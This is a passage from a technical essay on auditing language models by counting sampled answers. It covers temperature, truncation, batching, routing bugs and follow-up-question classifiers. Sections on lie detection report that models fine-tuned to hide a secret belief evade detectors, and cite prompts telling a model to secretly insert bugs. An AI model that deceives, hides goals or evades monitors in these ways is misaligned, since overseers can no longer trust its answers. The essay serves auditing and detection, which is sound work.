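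An answer that has not yet appeared might also be common. The test therefore computes a lower bound on the probability of the named answer and an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer, and stops only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. After 100 draws, the upper bound at a 5% error rate is about 6.6%. This is more than twice the 3% from the earlier formula because it has to hold for all unseen answers at once and at every point where the auditor might stop.

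The number of draws grows roughly with 1/δ², where δ is the gap between the two most common answers, and with 1/p for the named answer. A gap of 0.1 therefore takes up to about 64 times as many draws as a gap of 0.8. Ota and colleagues prove that no other test with the same guarantee can do much better unless p is very small. The certificate does not show whether the answer is correct. For an audit that needs the probability itself, a fixed k is simpler, and a small pilot with separate calls can show how large k should be.

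## What repeated answers measure

As an auditor draws more samples, the frequency of an answer approaches the probability that the interface returns it. However many samples the auditor draws, that probability can differ from the one the model assigns, because it also depends on the sampling settings, any reasoning before the answer and the servers that handle the requests.

### Temperature

The softmax formula divides every score by the temperature T. Since exp(z_i / T) equals exp(z_i) raised to the power 1/T, a token with probability p_i at temperature 1 has the following probability at temperature T:

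q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "no" has 0.1. At T = 2, the formula takes their square roots, 0.949 and 0.316, and rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25. As an auditor samples more answers at this temperature, the share of "yes" answers approaches 0.75.

If she knows T, she can undo the change by raising each frequency to the power T and rescaling. At T = 2, frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.5625 and 0.0625, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. But this works only if each category is a single token. Suppose "Yes" and "yes" are separate tokens with probabilities of 0.45 each. At T = 2 they together make up 81% of the draws, and correcting the combined frequency gives 0.95 instead of 0.90. She has to correct the frequency of each spelling before adding them. With longer answers, the temperature acts at every token, so correcting the frequency of the whole answer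 doesn't work either. At a temperature of zero, she can't recover the probabilities, because the top answer always appears whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

Sampling at a high temperature can help estimate the probability of rare answers. In a two-answer question, an answer with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in 1,000 draws at T = 1 and about 31 times at T = 2. After correcting for temperature, the standard error at T = 2 is about 37% of the true probability, compared with 100% at T = 1. Without the correction, the T = 2 estimate is about thirty times too high.

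This trick takes many more calls with a real vocabulary. Suppose "yes" and "no" share 99.9% of the probability in the same 9 to 1 ratio, and 100,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At T = 2, the irrelevant tokens make up 89% of the draws. The auditor can still correct the ratio of "yes" to "no", but needs about nine calls to get one usable answer.

At T = 1 she needs no correction. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) give this as the default temperature of its API.

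### Top-p truncation

Truncation can remove an answer, and then no formula can recover its probability from the samples. If "yes" has probability 0.995 and "no" has 0.005, then with top-p at 0.99, "yes" reaches the threshold alone and "no" never appears. With top-p at 0.999, "no" would appear about once in 200 calls.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic made this change, lowering its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use. An auditor who ran the same script before and after that date could have seen a rare answer disappear even though the model hadn't changed. Customers could set the value back to 0.999 at the time, but they can't on Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 5. Anthropic's migration guide doesn't give the current default as a number, so it is unconfirmed whether 0.99 still applies.

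An auditor can test for a top-p cutoff by asking many yes/no questions that the model nearly always answers the same way, about 1,000 times each, with reasoning off. If two tokens have essentially all the probability and top-p is 0.99, the less likely one either never appears or has a true probability of at least 1%. If the less likely answer appeared around 0.3% of the time on several questions, that would be evidence against a cutoff at 0.99.

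Distributions this lopsided occur in practice. In the fair-coin test that Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1, a top-p of 0.99 would have hidden "tails" completely. Rescaling raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens by only about 1% at most.

Truncation acts at every token. A top-p of 0.99 can remove up to 1% of the probability each time, so up to 87% of the 200-token texts that the model would have written without truncation could contain at least one forbidden token. With a top-p of 0.999, the limit is 18%. Most of the forbidden tokens may be harmless, but truncation can still change the reasoning and therefore the answer, even when both answers would remain possible at the last step.

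### Hidden reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning texts it might have written:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

Here x is the question, r is a reasoning text and a is the answer. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a logprob read after the reasoning gives only the last factor, p(a | x, r), for the one reasoning text the model sampled.

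Suppose that "yes" has a probability of 0.99 after 70% of a model's reasoning texts and 0.02 after the other 30%. The overall probability of "yes" is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. The logprob from a single run would give either 0.99 or 0.02, both far from 0.70, so the auditor has to repeat the question even if the interface returns logprobs.

She should also average the probabilities, not the logprobs. In this example, the average logprob corresponds to a probability of 0.31. Averaging the probabilities gives the right answer in the long run, but it reduces the variance by only about 6% compared with counting, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which reasoning text the model writes. Logprobs would save many more calls on a question where the reasoning leaves the answer open.

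The amount of reasoning can also change the distribution. Xiao and colleagues asked four models to produce a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, and collected 100 separate replies for each of 101 probabilities. For Llama 3.1 70B, the frequencies differed from the stated probabilities by 0.25 on average when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 0.12 when it gave both. Sampling error would account for only about 0.03. They then varied the length of the reasoning from 0 to 500 words. Longer reasoning helped Llama slightly, but it did not consistently help a GPT-4.1 model or Qwen 2.5 and sometimes increased the error.

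A sampled frequency is specific to one wording of the prompt and one level of reasoning, and an auditor should report both. The name of the level isn't always enough, because its meaning can change between models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so "high" is not the same setting on both.

### First tokens and written answers

Many multiple-choice tests use the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the first position of the reply and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. This is reasonable if the reply starts with the letter. But if the model starts with "Sure" 95% of the time, the four letters share at most 5% of the probability, and the most probable of them may not be the letter the model eventually writes.

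*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token answers with written answers for six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, and the rate fell to 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2.

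Refusals explain part of this. The smallest Llama 2 refused about half of the survey questions in its written replies, but the first-token method can still yield a letter when the model refuses. Prompt format also mattered. For the largest Llama 2, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time when the prompt included an example ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter.

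First-token readings also made models look less capable. The smallest Llama 2 scored 41.0% on MMLU from its written answers and 34.9% from its first tokens. The gap was larger for Gemma 7B in *Look at the Text* (2024), which scored 50.8% from written answers and 30.2% from first tokens.

These percentages describe small models from 2023 and 2024, and it would be a mistake to apply them to current ones. But the problem hasn't disappeared, since Gemma-4-E4B had formatting failures in the homework audit by Braun and colleagues.

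Newer studies mostly try to read the probability at a better position in the reply. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) has Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.3 70B reply in a fixed format and reads the probabilities right after the field name "stance", where the model must give its answer. "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" begin with the same token, so the method also reads the next position and multiplies the two probabilities.

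*Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a method that makes the model begin its answer with one of the listed options. This gives every option a probability, even one missing from a top-k list. But it measures how the model chooses when it has to start with an option, which may differ from how it answers freely. Top-k lists do not always omit options. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, the answer labels were consistently among the twenty most likely tokens for GPT-4o.

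Counting written answers measures what users read and avoids having to choose a token position at which to measure probability. This makes counts the better measure for many audits, even when token probabilities are available. But a count is a different feature from a first-token probability, not just a noisier version of it, so an auditor who has trained a classifier on first-token probabilities should retrain it on counts before relying on its results.

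### Rounding and batching

Standard error formulas assume independent draws from one distribution. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, defends this assumption on the grounds that the interface handles each request separately and keeps nothing from earlier ones. This rules out memory between calls, but the calls may still share hardware, software and other conditions that affect the answers.

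Rounding is the most common source of small differences. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together in a batch. An auditor's request can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is with other customers. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this dependence on batch size as a main reason most interfaces give different answers to identical requests.

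In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open-weight models on twelve combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. The models always chose the most likely token, which should have produced the same text every time. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, more than 90% of one model's answers to a maths benchmark diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. In one example, the probability of the word "know" fell from 49.75% to 46.64%, just enough for "have" to overtake it.

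Rounding matters less for counts than for single answers. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 on a 30-question maths contest, the least stable model's accuracy had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 percentage points with 16 answers per question and 0.4 points with 64. They attribute most of this variation to numerical precision. But ordinary sampling error with 16 answers per question would probably be one to two points, so rounding seems to affect which answer a given sample produces more than how often each answer comes up.

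*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) tested commercial conditions by resending 100 byte-identical ranking requests a day later. The ranking was identical in 78 replies, and the top item matched in 95. Further tests found typical agreement of 80.5% between repeats on the same day and 80.0% between days, ruling out the paper's original description of the changes as "overnight drift". The same inconsistency appeared at four providers.

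Some auditors set the temperature to zero, where answers can still vary, and count how often each answer appears. These counts measure how often rounding reverses a close decision. An answer that appears in 95 of 100 such calls could have a probability of 0.51.

### Caches, routes and filters

Prompt caching reuses the server's processing of the prompt but still samples each answer anew, so it should have little effect on the measured frequencies. A cache that stores whole replies can distort them much more. If a gateway between the auditor and the model returns the same saved reply 100 times, the auditor has only one draw but measures a frequency of 1. A fixed random seed can have the same effect. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) lists reused server state and correlated random streams among the conditions under which its model of independent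 calls fails.

Routing can mix several distributions. In August and September 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers, and InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 on the right server and 0.6 on the wrong one, an auditor whose requests are misrouted at random 16% of the time will measure about 0.85. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so later requests from the same user tended to go to the same server. One auditor could have measured 0.9 and another 0.6, each with a narrow confidence interval.

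A second bug changed the probabilities directly. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English reply. It affected Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. An audit of Sonnet 4 in that period would have measured the bug's effects as well as the model's own behaviour.

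Safety filters are also part of what the auditor measures. Classifiers for cyber and biological misuse run while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models generate a reply, and they can block the reply. OpenAI says that these safeguards sometimes interfere with legitimate work and that it keeps changing them. The share of blocked replies can therefore change while the model stays the same, especially in an audit about security or biology.

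A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. The name "gpt-5.6" is an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an auditor should record the specific model, not just the alias. Even that may not be enough. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed under the same version name.

### Does the time of day matter?

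For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, averaged each group of ten, and concluded that daily and weekly rhythms explained 20.3% of the variance in the averages. They suggest that providers may switch to cheaper ways of running a model when demand is high.

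The evidence for these rhythms is weak. Tschisgale and Wulff tested about 88 frequencies at the 5% level each and found six significant peaks, when chance alone would produce four or five.

The variance also supports this conclusion. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent draws should have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The reported strength of the six peaks and their 20.3% share imply that the actual variance was about 0.0069. If real rhythms had caused a fifth of the variance, it would have been about 0.0082. The model's performance may have changed slightly over time, but the data look very much like independent draws from one distribution.

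*Agents of Discovery* (2025) also found roughly stable average results when it ran GPT-4.1 on the same task over five days, although replies came faster at the weekend. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Anthropic denies lowering quality in response to demand or the time of day. An auditor has more reason to worry about bugs and updates than about a daily cycle, though this evidence doesn't prove that every provider is stable.

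### Checks an auditor can run

The simplest precaution is to spread the draws over time. An auditor can ask a question ten times in each of ten blocks, at different hours over a week, instead of 100 times in one minute. This requires no extra calls. If she has several questions, she should ask each one once before repeating any, so that a change on the server affects them all equally.

She can then test whether the blocks differ more than chance allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. With B blocks of m draws, x_b "yes" replies in block b and an overall frequency of p̂, the test divides the observed variance between blocks by the variance that independent draws would produce:

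D = Σ_b (x_b − m p̂)² / [ (B − 1) · m p̂(1 − p̂) ]

D should be close to 1. Suppose ten blocks of ten contain 9, 8, 10, 9, 3, 9, 8, 10, 4 and 10 "yes" replies. The overall frequency is 0.80, but D is 3.9, while ten blocks of independent draws would exceed about 1.9 only 5% of the time. (That cutoff is approximate for such small blocks. Shuffling the 100 replies between blocks many times gives a more reliable one.)

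These 100 replies contain about as much information as 26 independent ones (100/3.9), so the standard error rises from 0.04 to 0.08. But the auditor should first find out what happened in the two blocks with 3 and 4, because an average of two different systems may not be worth reporting.

The Dice Roll Method runs a similar test within single prompts and mostly finds no overdispersion. It compares the variance of the counts with their mean, which would be too lenient for yes/no answers. At p = 0.8, independent yes/no draws have a variance of only a fifth of the mean, so a ratio of 1 would indicate serious dependence.

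The test also has to treat each question separately. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item could contain as little information as one or two independent ratings. But it compared different items with the same correct label, and some items are harder than others. Accounting for this reduction in information is right when estimating a model's error rate over many items, but the reduction would be far too large for estimating the probability of one answer to one question.

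A low D does not rule out an error that stays constant throughout the audit. Truncation affects every block equally, and sticky routing can send every request to the same faulty server. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends recording identifiers for the service and for groups of related requests, since 2,000 dependent replies can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. The auditor can also look for routing problems by running some blocks from a second account. To look for saved replies, the auditor can request a few longer answers at the default temperature and check whether any match word for word.

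Finally, she can test her procedure on an open-weight model whose probabilities she can read. She runs the model on her own hardware, samples it with the same script and number of draws, and compares the frequencies with the true probabilities. With 200 questions, about 190 of the 95% intervals should contain the true probability. Fewer than about 184 would suggest a mistake in the settings, the sorting of replies or the formulas. If the procedure passes, she can send the same questions to a company that hosts the model. Any new discrepancy would come from the way the company serves it.

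## Follow-up questions as features

In some audits, the auditor asks the model dozens of yes/no questions, turns each reply into a number and trains a classifier on these numbers as features. Such audits don't need an accurate estimate of any single probability. Errors in separate features partly cancel, so repeated sampling is more likely to work here than in an audit of one answer. Whether it works depends mostly on how much the true probabilities vary from one item to the next.

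### An early lie detector

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to recognise when a model had just lied. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered correctly under an ordinary prompt. After each suspected lie they asked 48 fixed questions, each in its own copy of the conversation. Twenty-four questions concerned lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), ten were factual, and 14, such as whether blob fish can dance ballet, had no clear answer.

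The basic version recorded the model's more likely answer to each question as 1 or 0 and fed the 48 digits to a logistic regression, which multiplies each digit by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability of a lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5, trained the regression on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. A second version replaced each digit with the difference between the logprobs of "yes" and "no".

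AUROC of the two versions, for two of the three groups of questions:

| Test | Lie-related, yes/no | Lie-related, logprobs | Ambiguous, yes/no | Ambiguous, logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases like the training data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
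| Other models, told to lie | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The yes/no version performs as well as the logprob version on the easy tests but much worse on some of the hard ones. If a lie moves the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9, the more likely answer is still "yes", so the feature doesn't change. Repeated sampling would detect that shift, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested it as a substitute for logprobs but didn't test it.

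Counts of sampled answers probably couldn't recover everything in the logprob columns. The difference between the logprobs of "yes" and "no" is 6.9 when "yes" has a probability of 0.999 and 9.2 when it has a probability of 0.9999. The regression can use that gap, but an auditor would need about 10,000 draws in each case to detect it reliably.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute retested the logprob version. They trained it separately for each model, using 50 follow-up questions and a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. When a prompt told the models to lie, median balanced accuracy was 0.85 and AUROC was 0.93. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models to conceal something, such as a belief about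 the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs of the hidden belief. On the 13 resulting models, balanced accuracy fell to 0.50 and AUROC to 0.62.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop, because balanced accuracy was still near chance when Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector may pick up a general tendency to lie, since its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how often the model lied in its *next* answers. That could be why accuracy fell, because hiding one secret need not change a model's answers to unrelated questions, such as those about blob fish.

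Anthropic also mentions the hypothesis that lie detectors perform poorly because researchers train them on lies the tested model didn't write. That can't fully explain the poor results here, because Cooney and colleagues trained each detector on the model's own lies. Estimating the probabilities by counting answers wouldn't help either, since detection already failed with the exact probabilities.

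### How QueRE works

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, applied the same idea to ordinary mistakes. Their method, QueRE, predicts whether a model's answer is correct:

1. Ask the model a question and take its greedy answer, which always uses the most likely next token.
2. Append a follow-up question, such as "Are you sure?", and record the probability of "yes", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1.
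3. Do this separately for about 50 follow-up questions.
4. Add the model's probability of "yes" when asked about its confidence before and after answering. If the task has a fixed list of answers, add their probabilities too.
5. Train a logistic regression on items for which the correct answer is known.

The team wrote nine of the follow-up questions and had GPT-4 generate another 40. Many have nothing to do with the answer, such as "Can you create images?" The regression works if the probabilities of the replies differ between right and wrong answers, even when the replies are untrue. This helps because models describe themselves badly. In a summary of *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17% to 27% of yes/no questions.

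Sam and colleagues also tried replacing the questions with unrelated sentences about forests and deserts. These generally worked less well than real questions but still carried some information about correctness.

### Where it wins and loses

The team trained on 1,000 items for the GPT models and Llama 3 70B, and on up to 5,000 for the smaller Llama models, and usually tested on another 1,000. They compared QueRE with several alternatives, including self-consistency and semantic entropy, which can both work on text alone. Both methods sample ten answers. Self-consistency measures how often the answers agree, while semantic entropy groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups.

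AUROC for predicting correct answers, with the best alternative in each case:

| Task | Model | QueRE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.75, semantic entropy |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55, semantic entropy |
| CodeContests (programming) | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.60, list of top probabilities |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.56, semantic entropy |
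| Natural Questions (open answers) | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.71, semantic entropy |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.70, self-consistency |
| SQuAD (open answers about a passage) | GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 0.66, self-consistency |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.74, list of top probabilities |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3 70B | 0.95 | 0.80, one confidence question |
| SQuAD | Llama 3 70B | 0.89 | 0.78, one confidence question |

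QueRE's largest leads over the sampling methods on GPT models are in maths and programming, where those methods may have been weak. Self-consistency scored exactly 0.5000 for GPT-4o mini on CodeContests, as it would if every item got the same score. Perhaps no two of the ten sampled programs matched word for word. Self-consistency might have done much better if it had run the programs to compare them, or compared only the final numbers in maths.

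On open questions, at least one of the two sampling methods beat QueRE in three of the four GPT cases, counting self-consistency's 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on SQuAD. The margins are one to three points, and an AUROC near 0.7 on 1,000 test items has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, so the results are best read as a tie. But QueRE used reported probabilities for about 50 questions, while the sampling methods used ten answers. With text-only access, running QueRE with ten draws per question would take about 500 calls per answer, so it makes sense for an auditor to try the ten-answer methods first.

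The gap between Llama and GPT is also unexplained. Training data isn't the reason, since Llama 3 70B had the same 1,000 items as the GPT models. An auditor of a commercial model should expect an AUROC closer to 0.7 than to 0.95 on such questions.

Sam and colleagues also ran five tests with fixed answer options on five models. QueRE had the highest AUROC in only nine of the 25 combinations. It did worst against classifiers that read the model's internal activations. On a hate-speech test, these classifiers scored 0.96 to 1.00 for the three Llama models, while QueRE scored 0.79 to 0.86. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, QueRE never came first or scored above 0.62. All five of its losses on GPT models were to a classifier trained on the top five token probabilities, which are also unavailable with text-only access.

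A classifier trained on one model also performed worse on another. On SQuAD, a classifier trained on Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.83 on the 70B model, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the 70B model's own data. The question "Do you think your answer is correct?" scored 0.78 alone, so it is a sensible baseline for any auditor considering 50 questions.

### Detecting harmful system prompts

Sam and colleagues also used the features to detect system prompts that make a model misbehave. For yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset, they wrote three helpful system prompts and three harmful ones, such as an instruction to answer incorrectly. One harmful prompt cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 87% to 32%. For programming, they told the model to secretly insert bugs but otherwise behave normally.

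Accuracy in telling normal from manipulated models:

| Task | Model | QueRE | List of top probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CodeContests | GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.88 |

These results are much stronger than those for correctness, but the task is probably easier because the system prompt is still in the conversation when the model answers the follow-up questions. A model given the system prompt "You are a harmful AI system" is likely to answer "Do you follow ethical guidelines?" differently, regardless of its answer to the BoolQ question.

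Harmless changes don't seem to set off the detector. A classifier could barely distinguish GPT-4o mini with no system prompt from the same model with a system prompt telling it to be helpful and cautious (accuracy 0.54). But the team describes no test on a harmful prompt absent from the training data, and an auditor looking for tampering won't know the wording in advance. Cooney and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the features would catch a narrow, unfamiliar instruction as reliably as the prompts used in training.

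### The evidence for sampling

All these results used reported probabilities. To see whether QueRE works without them, Sam and colleagues took GPT-3.5's features on HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up content in ChatGPT's replies. They replaced each probability with the average of k simulated yes/no draws and retrained the regression. Over five random seeds, the AUROC fell by less than two points. They concluded that the method works with interfaces that return no probabilities.

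That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. With the reported probabilities, QueRE's AUROC for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval was 0.589, only 8.9 points above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A loss of two points would be more than a fifth of that advantage. If sampling removed the same share of the advantage for GPT-4o mini on CodeContests, where the AUROC was 0.79, the loss would be six or seven points.

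Sam and colleagues also simulated the replies. They read the probabilities from GPT-3.5's top-k logprobs and drew from them with a random number generator, so every draw was a "yes" or "no" from a fixed distribution. On live text-only calls, some replies would be refusals or explanations, and the server could change between draws.

The settings may also differ. Sam and colleagues propose high-temperature sampling, but the counts would estimate a different feature unless the auditor corrects for the temperature. She can't force a greedy answer from Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra because their temperature is fixed. She can sample one answer and ask every follow-up question about it, but Astra will also reason before each "yes" or "no".

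The direct evidence on sampling comes from one simulation, on one dataset, with a model whose main version OpenAI is about to retire. Cooney and colleagues used logprobs throughout, so their study doesn't add to this evidence. These limitations don't show that sampling fails.

### Proposition 1

Sam and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for sampling. Let n be the number of training items, β₀ the best weights for the true probabilities, and β̂ the weights that the regression learns from sampled answers. Their Proposition 1 states that β̂ approaches β₀ as n and k grow, with an error of order

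1/√n + √n/k

The first term is the usual error from a limited number of training items. The second is the error from estimating each probability with k draws.

The proposition is true only for the regression used in its proof, where each item appears once and its features are averages of k draws. As stated, the proposition describes a different regression, in which every draw is a separate row of data, so each item appears k times with features of 0 or 1.

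A small example shows why the other version fails. Suppose there is one follow-up question, and the probability of "yes" is 0.4 for half the items and 0.6 for the rest. The model's answer is correct 20% of the time in the 0.4 group and 80% in the 0.6 group, so the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), rise from −1.39 to 1.39. The true weight is this rise divided by the difference in the probability of "yes", or 2.77/0.2 = 13.9.

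Each draw can instead be treated as its own row. Among the "yes" draws, 40% come from the 0.4 group and 60% from the 0.6 group, so the answer is correct in 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 56% of them. Among the "no" draws, it is correct in 44%. The regression weight is therefore ln(0.56/0.44) − ln(0.44/0.56), or 0.48. More draws add more rows, but each row is as noisy as before, so the weight stays at 0.48 for any k. With averages, the frequencies approach 0.4 and 0.6 as k grows, and the weight approaches 13.9.

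The averaged version still needs several assumptions:

- The log-odds of a correct answer must be a weighted sum of the true probabilities.
- The draws must be independent, with the true probability as their mean.
- Both n and k must be much larger than the number of features. With about 50 features, ten draws per question don't satisfy this.
- The best weights must be unique. But the list of follow-ups includes "Do you think your answer is correct?", which is also the wording of the confidence question asked after the answer. If both enter the regression, the two columns are identical and the weight can be divided between them in any proportion.

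In practice, Sam and colleagues use a regression that penalises large weights, which makes the solution unique. The proposition covers the regression without that penalty.

The √n/k term also implies, oddly, that with k fixed, collecting more training items makes the error bound worse. The term arises because the proof lets a matrix that measures the curvature of the fit shrink like 1/√n. But this matrix is an average over the items, so it settles at a fixed value as n grows, provided no feature duplicates others.

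The proof cites a more useful comparison, a 1985 paper by Leonard Stefanski and Raymond Carroll on logistic regression with measurement error. In their setting, small errors produce a bias of the order of the error variance. An average of k draws has variance p(1 − p)/k, so the bias is of order 1/k and the total error is of order 1/√n + 1/k. The published bound is still valid for averages, because √n/k is larger than 1/k, but it is looser than necessary.

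The difference affects anyone who uses the formula to choose k, the number of draws per question. If there are 1,000 training items and the unknown constants are all 1, making the sampling term as small as the 1/√n term takes 1,000 draws per question under the published rate and about 32 under the corrected rate.

Both rates concern the weights, but an auditor mostly cares about predictions. If she trains and tests with ten draws per question, she needs weights that work well for noisy frequencies rather than exact probabilities, and the regression learns roughly those. She still can't recover the information lost in the noise.

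### How much signal survives

For one feature, the loss is easy to calculate. The sampled frequencies vary across items for two reasons, because the true probabilities differ and because the draws are random. The two variances add up, so the share of the variance that comes from real differences is

Var(p) / ( Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/k )

where E means the average over items. This share is also the squared correlation between the frequency and the true probability. In an ordinary linear regression with one feature, the fitted weight shrinks by exactly this factor.

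Dividing through by Var(p) gives k/(k + r), where r = E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p). Here r is the number of draws at which half the variance in the observed frequencies comes from differences in p and half from sampling noise.

Suppose the probabilities of "yes" follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, with many near 0 and many near 1. Their variance is 0.125, and p(1 − p) also averages 0.125, so r, the average of p(1 − p) divided by the variance, is 1. If the probabilities instead cluster around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, their variance is only 0.0025, while p(1 − p) averages 0.0875, so r = 35.

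Share of the variance that reflects real differences:

| True probabilities | r | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 2 | 33% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Near 0.9, standard deviation 0.05 | 35 | 3% | 22% | 74% | 97% |

So ten draws are plenty for some questions and nearly useless for others. Many of QueRE's questions may be in the second group. A model will probably answer "Are you capable of translating languages?" with a confident "yes" whatever the item, so the useful information is in small changes to a probability that stays near 1.

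Suppose a feature is normally distributed with the same variance among right and wrong answers, and separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.80 when measured without sampling noise. If only 22% of the measured variance within each group is real and the rest is sampling noise, the AUROC falls to about 0.65. If 74% is real, it falls to 0.77. A classifier with 50 features can lose less if the features carry different information, or more if it depends on a few features whose values are tightly clustered.

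This may explain the small loss on HaluEval, if GPT-3.5's answers varied widely from item to item. Sam and colleagues don't report the spread of each feature, so readers can't check. An auditor can measure it with a small sample by asking each follow-up question ten times on about 100 items. She averages p̂(1 − p̂) × 10/9 over the items to estimate E[p(1 − p)], then subtracts a tenth of this from the variance of the frequencies to estimate Var(p). If the frequencies have a variance of 0.01125 and the estimate of E[p(1 − p)] is 0.0875, then Var(p) is 0.0025 and r is 35. If the subtraction gives zero or less, she has found no measurable differences between items and can probably drop the question.

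### More questions or more draws

A budget of 500 calls per answer could pay for 50 questions with ten draws each, ten questions with 50 draws, or 500 questions with a single draw. Suppose all the questions are equally informative, have the same r and make independent errors. Each sampled feature is then worth k/(k + r) of an exact one, and N calls pay for N/k questions, so the whole budget is worth

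N / (k + r)

exact features. This is largest at k = 1. With r = 1, the 500 calls are worth 250 exact features at one draw per question and 45 at ten draws. With r = 35, they are worth 14 and 11, so the choice hardly matters.

Overlap between real questions weakens the case for asking hundreds of them, but it never by itself makes repeating one question the better choice. "Are you sure?", "Are you certain?" and "Are you positive?" may have almost the same probability of "yes" on every item. Even if the probabilities were identical, asking a paraphrase would be as good as asking the original question again. A stronger objection is that each new question adds a weight for the regression to learn. With 500 questions and 1,000 training items, the regression would fit a lot of noise. The auditor can limit this by averaging the replies to paraphrases into one feature.

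Later questions may also be less informative than the first ones. Sam and colleagues found diminishing returns with Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, where five to ten follow-ups gave an AUROC of roughly 0.90 and all 50 gave 0.95. They used exact probabilities in that test and varied k in a different one, so they didn't measure the trade-off between more follow-ups and a larger k. The earlier finding on model provenance, that extra passages were a better use of the budget than extra draws, is consistent with the formula.

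Draws need not be equal across questions either. Noise in question j adds β_j² E[p_j(1 − p_j)]/k_j to the variance of the final score, where β_j is the question's weight. For a fixed total number of draws, the sum of these terms is smallest when k_j is proportional to

|β_j| √( E[p_j(1 − p_j)] )

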